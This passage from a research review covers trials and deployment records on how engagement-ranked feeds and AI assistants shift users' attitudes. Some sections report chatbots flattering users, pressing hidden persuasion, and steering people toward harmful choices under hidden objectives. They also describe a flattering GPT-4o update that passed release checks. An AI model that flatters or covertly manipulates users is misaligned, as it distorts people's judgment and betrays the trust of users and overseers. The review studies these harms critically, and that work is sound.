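Other trials found changes in belief. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a newest-first feed, a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Its readers came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party, and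 they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from those of people with other feeds. In an experiment described in University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, changing how a system picked content also changed the conclusions people drew.

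### Turning a feed on and turning it off

The early Meta trials took people off an algorithmic feed that many had used for years. If the feed had already changed them, a few months without it might not change them back. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of moving people onto an algorithmic feed as well as off it. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the trial, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

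| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04, not significant |
| View that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01, not significant |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02, not significant |
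| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Policy priorities are the closest of these outcomes to a preference because they concern what people want the government to work on. Views about the investigations and the war mix values with beliefs about the facts. Switching to the algorithm did not change party loyalty.

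Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the combined attitudes, which excludes a reversal close to 0.12. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed, and people who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. The chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so following these activists changes that feed too. At the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not.

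Because the follow list keeps supplying the same kind of post, a system doesn't need to push a person repeatedly, as it would if their old opinions kept returning. The person's preferences may have changed only a little.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences between people who had picked the chronological feed and everyone else. For example, they were older and better educated, and read more hard news on X. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, but they can't exclude hidden differences, such as a stronger wish to control one's own feed. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, so the estimates for switching the algorithm on are also much less precise than those for switching it off. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020, which could matter because an algorithm that promotes one side can shift average opinion,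 while one that promotes both sides may move people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

### Effects on what people post

All of these trials change the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users, so the people who write the posts hardly notice. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that the trials therefore miss a second effect. Ranking by engagement rewards some messages over others, people who post learn which ones spread, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. On this account, ranking could have a large effect on public debate even if its effects on individual readers are small or mixed.

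The reason is that both groups in a trial read from the same stock. Let $Y(f, s)$ be the average attitude of people who read feed $f$ when the available posts are $s$. Write $E$ for an engagement-ranked feed and $C$ for a chronological one, and let $s_E$ and $s_C$ be the posts people would write if everyone had that feed. The full effect of ranking by engagement is

$$Y(E, s_E) - Y(C, s_C) = \underbrace{Y(E, s_E) - Y(C, s_E)}_{\text{measured by the trial}} + \underbrace{Y(C, s_E) - Y(C, s_C)}_{\text{effect of the changed supply}}.$$

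Suppose that 20 of every 100 posts are hostile when most feeds rank by engagement, and that only 10 would be hostile otherwise. Suppose also that ranking doubles the share of hostile posts a reader sees. In a trial, people on the ranked feed then see 40 hostile posts per 100 and people on the chronological feed see 20, a difference of 20. If no feed had ever ranked by engagement, readers would have seen 10, so the full difference is 30. The trial's difference is smaller because the control group also reads posts written to rank well.

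Clementson's article is a commentary, so it can't measure the size of the second term. But the people who ran the trials take its argument seriously. Liu and colleagues list the fixed supply of videos as one shortcoming of their design. Stray and colleagues expect a ranking adopted by a whole platform to reduce polarization more than theirs did, partly because journalists, politicians and other prominent posters would adapt to it.

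Brady's participants did not change what they posted, but this is weak evidence against Clementson's argument because the trial changed what they read, not how far their own posts travelled. To test the argument, researchers would have to change the audience that people's posts reach, ideally for whole communities at once, and then see what those people post.

If the argument is right, a system can also raise engagement by changing the people who produce its content. A recommender that only predicts clicks could do this without planning to, because writers compete for places in its recommendations.

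### Did the algorithm gain from the change?

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm raised engagement and shifted attitudes, but one need not have caused the other. The posts it selected had collected almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and such posts would hold readers' attention whether or not their opinions changed. Readers need not agree with the posts either, since a 2026 audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that X amplifies content at odds with many users' own values.

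Liu and colleagues found that slanted recommendations changed how long moderates watched without measurably changing their attitudes. Moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and those who had started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner in another. Watch time changed because the videos did or did not suit the preferences viewers already had.

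Engagement also doesn't follow attitudes in any regular way when both change. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested made people slightly less polarized, while daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement. The version published in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), differs on this point, and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports lower engagement. Even a clear drop could mean that hostile posts hold people's attention, rather than that calmer readers are worth less to the platform.

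The political trials measure engagement while the groups' feeds still differ, so their results don't separate the effect of the current feed from changes in the people. Google's method for ads would separate them. After some weeks on different feeds, both groups would get the same feed, and any remaining difference in use would come from how the people had changed.

Even that would show only that a changed user is worth more, not that a recommender had learned this in training. In several of the trials, the researchers wrote the rankings themselves. Where they tested a platform's own algorithm, they compared finished feeds, so X's promotion of conservative posts could come from the pursuit of clicks, the owner's wishes or the posts available. A more direct test would randomly assign users to two recommenders that differ only in their horizon, one trained on the next click and the other on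 a month of clicks. If the second more often showed posts that people rarely click on now but that change what they click on later, the longer horizon would be the likely cause. Researchers with a browser extension can reorder a platform's feed but can't retrain the system behind it. Outsiders could try this test on Bluesky, where Brady's team built its own feeds.

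## Trials of AI assistants with human participants

The trials of feeds measured people's opinions and their use of a platform, but could seldom connect the two. Trials of AI assistants can connect them more closely, because researchers can ask people right after a conversation what they now think and how they rate the assistant. But in most of these trials, the researchers told the assistant how to influence people, so a large effect shows what an assistant can do but not whether training would lead it to do so.

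### Flattery that changes people and pleases them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human advisers with 11 language models that had not been instructed to flatter. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of test cases consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them. The 49 per cent figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero.

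Cheng and colleagues then ran three trials with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

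People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points higher on being in the right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. In the other two trials, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply. The effects were larger in these trials, with willingness to repair 1.45 and 1.03 points lower. When these participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one.

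Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. After the live chat, they rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 per cent higher. A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings would therefore reinforce the replies that left people less willing to apologize. Because the change in willingness and the reward occur in the same conversation, this would happen even if the system were myopic, meaning that it optimized only for reward within the current conversation.

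The trial doesn't establish that people rated the reply higher because it changed their judgment. Someone who already felt justified may simply enjoy being told so, and might have rated the reply just as highly if it hadn't changed their view. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the reply would then affect the rating directly, and the change in judgment would be a side effect, like the loss of trust in the clickbait example. If the pleasant tone explains the rating, a developer could look for replies that please people as much without distorting their judgment, but no such reply exists if people give the higher rating because they have become surer of themselves.

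### Flattery compared with ordinary advice

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with condemning ones. They did not include neutral replies, because readers often took those as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the condemning replies, which may have made people more contrite than they would have been without any advice, and may have led them to give lower ratings out of annoyance.

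*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of conflicts with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not lead participants to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that the critical version Cheng and colleagues used accounts for part of the gap in willingness to apologize.

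Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, added a group that consulted no AI. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they chatted with a baseline AI or a version instructed to flatter more, or went straight to the decision. The baseline AI was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning.

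Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting with the AI than those who had no chat. If this flattery had hardened their inclinations, they should have ended up further apart, as 82 per cent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result had expected. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the AI still supplied useful facts and counterarguments, and that users allow for the flattery they are used to. The more flattering version brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart.

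That doesn't show what happens in a personal conflict. Someone deciding how to invest can use the facts an AI supplies, whatever its tone. In a personal conflict, the AI gets only one side's account, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. But their trials had no group that consulted nobody, so they can't show whether asking a flattering AI makes people less willing to apologize than keeping the matter to themselves would.

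Conlon and Schwardmann also found a limit to how much flattery people want. Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar pattern with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement was 82 per cent accurate, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary model and 9 per cent for a strongly flattering version. In trials with 398 people, who discussed policies or asked for feedback on emails, participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary model. Each trial had only about 50 people per version,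 so it could easily have missed small differences.

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. These people were more likely than the others to report that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The neutral version was probably less agreeable than the models most people use, so this result is consistent with the other two. Approval seems to rise with flattery up to roughly the level of ordinary models and then level off or fall. A developer who trains on approval would therefore lose some approval by making an assistant more candid and gain little by making it more flattering. This would be expected if earlier training had pushed models to the level of flattery users like best, but companies may also have reached that level by deliberately choosing a friendly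 style.

### Persuasion on request

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far an AI can move opinions when its only task is to persuade. Participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Some discussed the proposal with an AI instructed to persuade by providing information, others discussed it with a human persuader, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

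People recruited at random moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, had spent eight paid hours preparing and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. After about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, they moved opinions by 9.7 points.

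The AI's advantage came largely from the amount it could write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and persuaded no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

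The AI also changed what people did. In a separate trial, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants re-rate the policies after a median of ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after talking to the AI or the canvassers about the charity, people were no more generous than the control group when they faced a new decision.

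### Persuasion in ordinary use

People rarely ask an assistant to change their opinions, so an assistant serving its operator's goals has to work persuasion into conversations about other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features, which 3,160 American voters used for several months. After four weeks, the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions for some users. When a conversation touched on jobs, money or welfare, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but at most once per conversation and only where the remark fitted naturally.

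Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The hidden campaign changed the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points. The 95 per cent interval for the hidden campaign's effect on this share runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have had no effect.

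Lack of exposure to the topic explains part of the difference. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances for basic income to come up, 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. The instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was about $0.034/0.51 \approx 0.07$ standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

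The arguments were also short. The median hidden remark was 54 words long, while the open conversation devoted 212 words to the subject. If persuasion grew in proportion to length, 54 words would produce an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, not far from 0.07. But length can't be the only factor, because participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, and they moved no further.

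Fading may explain some of the remaining difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately but that of the hidden remarks only in the final survey, after varying delays. The campaign's effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations gave an opening for the topic within a day of the survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening within a week. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so Velez and colleagues warn against treating the figures as causal. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted either.

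Users of the modified chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the unmodified version rated theirs, and they were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. They did not use it measurably less during the trial, but the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to stay in the background. In other trials, the hidden aim concerned the decision people wanted help with. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had participants make financial or emotional decisions with an assistant that, in some conditions, had a hidden manipulative objective. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, report that such assistants steered people towards harmful choices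 even when researchers gave them only the aim and no instructions about which tactics to use.

Smith and colleagues tested whether pointing out an AI assistant's manipulation protects people from it. Their 488 participants asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. In one of the two conditions compared, the chat window flagged manipulative messages, highlighted the relevant words, and explained the tactic and the incentive it might serve. With these notices, participants' beliefs shifted 78 per cent less towards the AI's objective.

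Merely labeling a reply as AI-generated does much less to protect people. In one of the trials by Cheng and colleagues, half of the participants believed that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much. In the trial by Smith and colleagues, knowing what the AI was trying to get them to believe apparently protected people. The researchers could design notices disclosing this because they had written the AI's objective themselves. An assistant that has learned from ratings to please its users has no such instruction to disclose, and people may object less when they learn that it has been agreeing with them.

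### Wanting an assistant without enjoying it more

Flattery and persuasion work within a conversation. A system that depends on return visits could also benefit by making people want to come back, whether or not they enjoy it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured the pleasure of an experience ("liking") separately from the desire to continue it ("wanting"). This distinction comes from research on addiction.

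For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The AI was an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers changed how strongly it sought a relationship by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. At the lowest of five strengths it was cold and formal, and at the highest it joked, confided in the user and claimed to have feelings. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

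At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and it rose faster with the warm versions. At the end, people who had used the warm versions were also 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial keenness. A single conversation had no such effect. The warm versions did not measurably improve people's emotional health or social lives.

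Wanting rose while enjoyment declined, but the changes were small, and people still liked the warm versions better on average. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. That may reflect attachment, or just the usual feeling when something familiar ends. The researchers also offered participants extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and users of the warm and cold versions accepted about equally often on average.

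Kirk and colleagues report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some people will fall into this group by chance, because it is defined by whether two noisy trends go up or down, so the comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person fell into the group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When people also talked about personal matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

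Participants' attachment and interest in future companionship were highest with a moderately warm version and lower with the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that had the greatest effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a comparable trial of flattery. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. People generally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering AI than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering AI were also less satisfied with their conversations with other people (5.51 against 5.70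 out of 7), although they spent no less time with them.

The kitchen that served dull food for a month made its own food look better by lowering its customers' expectations. The flattering AI seems to have gained a similar advantage by raising the standard of effortless understanding that friends and family had to meet. Ibrahim and colleagues found that satisfaction fell as people felt less understood by others relative to the AI. They estimate that this shift accounted for 41 per cent of the drop.

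Neither trial measured whether people would come back more often, because the researchers set the schedule. Still, among the possible preference changes in these trials, a stronger inclination to consult an AI is one of the clearest candidates for a change that would help the system that caused it.

The following effects are not directly comparable, because the scales and the comparison groups differ.

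| Trial | Exposure | Change | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, flattering against critical AI | One chat | Willingness to repair a conflict: −0.49 on a 7-point scale | Measured straight afterwards |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive AI against neutral chat | One chat, median 14 minutes | Agreement with a policy: +12.9 out of 100 | +1.9 after a median of ten months |
| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | One chat | Support for a basic income: 21 percentage points | Measured straight afterwards |
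| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Eight weeks | Support for a basic income: 1 percentage point | Measured at the end |
| Kirk and colleagues, warm against cold AI | Four weeks | Interest in AI companionship: +5.8 out of 100 | Measured at the end |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, flattering against neutral AI | Three weeks | Preference for people over AI as advisers: −0.37 on a 7-point scale | Held throughout the three weeks |

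### Instructed influence and learned influence

Hackenburg, Velez and Sabour each gave an assistant a goal that involved changing the user. An operator with a political or commercial aim could do the same, and these trials are good evidence about that danger. By contrast, an assistant trained on approval has not been told to change anyone, and it will learn to do so only if the change, or the behaviour that causes it, earns a higher score. A large effect in a trial of instructed persuasion answers the first of the four questions, whether people can be changed, but provides no evidence on the other three.

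For the second question, participants' ratings are more informative than the size of the change. Flattery earned better ratings than criticism, and open persuasion probably earns worse ratings as well. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages to which their chatbot had replied with a hidden argument, and generated a second reply to each under the openly persuasive instructions. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the hidden version 0.41 standard deviations higher, and 0.76 higher in the cases where the open version brought up basic income. Training an assistant on approval would therefore tend to stop it from arguing with its users, at least when they haven't asked for an argument, even though arguing openly produced the biggest changes of opinion in the table.

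Training on approval might still make an assistant more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants enjoyed the conversation more, and felt they had learned more, when the AI could write at full length and speed, which was also when it persuaded them most. False claims were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true ones. If developers reward answers that seem informative, an assistant could learn to make many claims, some of them false, which would make it more persuasive even though it was never rewarded for changing minds.

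How strongly user feedback favours warmth depends on the period it covers. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences after single conversations, when warm versions have their greatest advantage. Ratings gathered over a month would favour warmth less, since people tire of its superficial appeal. Rewarding return visits over a month might favour it more, by rewarding attachment, if people's growing desire for company brings them back.

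None of these trials answers the third question, because none trained an assistant on its participants' reactions. Williams and colleagues trained models on approval, but their users were simulated. Han and colleagues used hearts given by real people, but they measured what the chatbot wrote and how people rated it, not whether those people had changed. The flattery that Cheng and colleagues found in 11 ordinary models came from training, but researchers disagree about which stage produced it.

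A more direct trial would combine the two kinds of research. Developers would train one copy of an assistant on its users' ratings and another on a measure that doesn't depend on how users feel, such as independent judgments of the advice. They would then randomly assign people to use one of the copies for some weeks and ask them the questions Cheng and Ibrahim asked. If the first group became less willing to apologize than the second, or less satisfied with their friends, the difference in reward would be the cause. Such a trial needs access to a company's training system and many of its users. Studies of real chat logs need less cooperation from companies, but the people in them chose their own assistants and topics.

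## What records of deployed systems show

Companies run recommenders and assistants for hundreds of millions of people, and some publish how they train these systems and how users respond. Outside researchers have audited a few products. These records cover systems in daily use, but companies choose what to publish and usually measure how much people use a service rather than what they want.

### How far ahead commercial recommenders look

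In 2012, YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which reports on an industry workshop, clicks fell at first, but over the long term more users kept coming back. One possible explanation is that viewers had been growing tired of clickbait.

Later systems at YouTube explicitly planned ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 system that used reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which rewards may come many steps after the choices that led to them. The engineers judged the system by how long people spent watching. It only proposed candidate videos, and other components chose what appeared on the final page.

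*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube that resembles the ideal comparison of long and short time horizons. One recommender maximized total engagement over a number of days, while the existing one maximized immediate reward. Both had the same network structure and inputs. The researchers compared how much engagement each produced but did not track whether users' tastes developed differently.

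By 2024, YouTube was using long-horizon training on its main pages. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that the company launched first on the page where people watch videos, and later on the home page and Shorts. For each candidate video, the system estimates the probability $p_{\text{clk}}$ that the user will click on it and the probability $p_{\text{abd}}$ that the user will give up on the list at that point. It also estimates the *lift*, which is the total future reward expected if the user clicks on the video minus the total expected if the user gives up. It then sorts the videos by

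$$\frac{p_{\text{clk}}}{p_{\text{clk}} + p_{\text{abd}}} \cdot R_{\text{lift}}.$$

If 20 per cent of users would click on video A, 10 per cent would give up, and the lift is 3, the video scores 2. If 10 per cent would click on video B, 10 per cent would give up, and the lift is 5, it scores 2.5 and ranks first, although fewer people would click on it.

The reward measures how satisfied users are with what they watch. If a video changes viewers so that later videos satisfy them more, the added satisfaction counts towards the first video's lift, just as it would if that video had led them to a good series. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this training could reveal an incentive to change viewers, if the gain arrives soon enough.

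The design of YouTube's system limits what it could learn. It trains on users' histories from the past few days, so it would mostly miss slow changes in taste, and its network has only about 10,000 parameters. It also assumes that future reward depends only on the video a user clicks, so a video that people see and skip gets no credit for what they do later. The system would therefore be unlikely to learn to polarize users with posts they rarely click, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did. In live tests, the first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent, and a later improvement added 0.66 per cent. Gains of that size could easily come just from matching videos better to users' existing tastes.

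Other companies train their systems to increase return visits. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users, evaluates its search rankings with a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day, according to *SaFRO* (2026).

Pinterest, where people collect images and ideas, rewards its recommender for broadening what people engage with. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied users who were active on at most one day a week. About 4 per cent of them moved to at least three days a week and stayed there for two weeks. Saving posts and exploring a topic in depth predicted this move, whereas skimming many topics did not, once the researchers had allowed for how many posts a person saw. They then trained the recommender to encourage the behaviour that predicted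 frequent use.

For one of the new rewards, Pinterest doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with a post unlike any of their recorded interests. Wang and colleagues argue that people stay longer if the service helps them find new uses for it as well as serving their existing preferences. In a live test, the share of weekly users who used Pinterest in two or more ways rose by 0.18 per cent, and saves on the home feed rose by 0.42 per cent.

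This recommender is rewarded when people's recorded interests widen, and training it this way widens them slightly. But an interest counts as new if it is missing from the person's Pinterest history, so a lifelong gardener who looks at plants there for the first time would count as having a new interest.

### Angry replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared what X showed people with what they said they valued. In September and October 2024, 715 American users answered a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. They also installed a browser extension that recorded two feeds, one with posts from accounts they followed and one ranked by X's algorithm. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed.

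The researchers then calculated how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the values in their feeds and in the posts they reacted to. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
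| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they marked as favourites | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but X's ranking tended to promote posts that expressed other values. A second study gave a similar result for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes the mismatch. A user sees an infuriating post and replies to it. X's algorithm predicts how likely the user is to reply to each new post, and it has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. It therefore shows the user more posts of the same kind, which draw more replies. Only 6.8 per cent of the recorded reactions were replies, but if each reply had a weight of 27 and every other reaction a weight of 1, replies would account for $68 \times 27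 = 1{,}836$ points out of every 1,000 reactions, and all the others for 932.

The evidence for the loop is weaker than for the mismatch. The researchers had only 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, which would include about 65 replies, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. Some support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that the reply predictor had contributed more than anything else to people seeing "ragebait" (quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). X had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

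This loop does not require anyone's preferences to change. A user whose values and temper stayed the same would still get an increasingly infuriating feed as the algorithm learned which posts they answer. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), senior author Michael Bernstein explains that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms mistake both for a desire to see more.

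An earlier study of the same platform, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, also suggests that the algorithm exploits reactions people already have. Users only slightly preferred the tweets in their engagement-ranked feed to those in a chronological feed, and they were less likely to want the political tweets that the ranking selected. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service. If the ranking had also made users easier to please, they should have been happier with the tweets it selected.

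Exploitation could still change people. Someone who answers infuriating posts every day may develop a habit of doing so and become more predictable, as Russell feared. The audit surveyed people's values only once, so it can't detect such a change, though the randomized trial by Gauthier and colleagues did find that X's algorithm shifted some political attitudes. To look for a habit, researchers could track what share of the hostile posts a person sees he or she replies to over several months. If that share rises, the person may have changed, whereas more replies at the same share would mean only that the feed is showing more hostile posts.

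### How a ChatGPT update became flattering

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's instructions on 27 April, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

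OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer statement of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines several reward signals, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

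A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings score the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours the honest answer until the ratings make up a third of the total, and then it favours the flattering one. A series of small changes could raise the ratings' share past a third even if each one seemed harmless.

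OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, though it called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with a model that had every other change but no signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings are therefore a likely contributing cause, but nobody outside the company can estimate how much they contributed.

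OpenAI's checks before the release missed the model's sycophancy for different reasons. The model did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look specifically for flattery. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it based on that result.

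The trial with real users was probably the weakest safeguard of the four. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Training had just rewarded the model for thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial as well. Public tests had often missed the problem in Williams and colleagues' simulations too.

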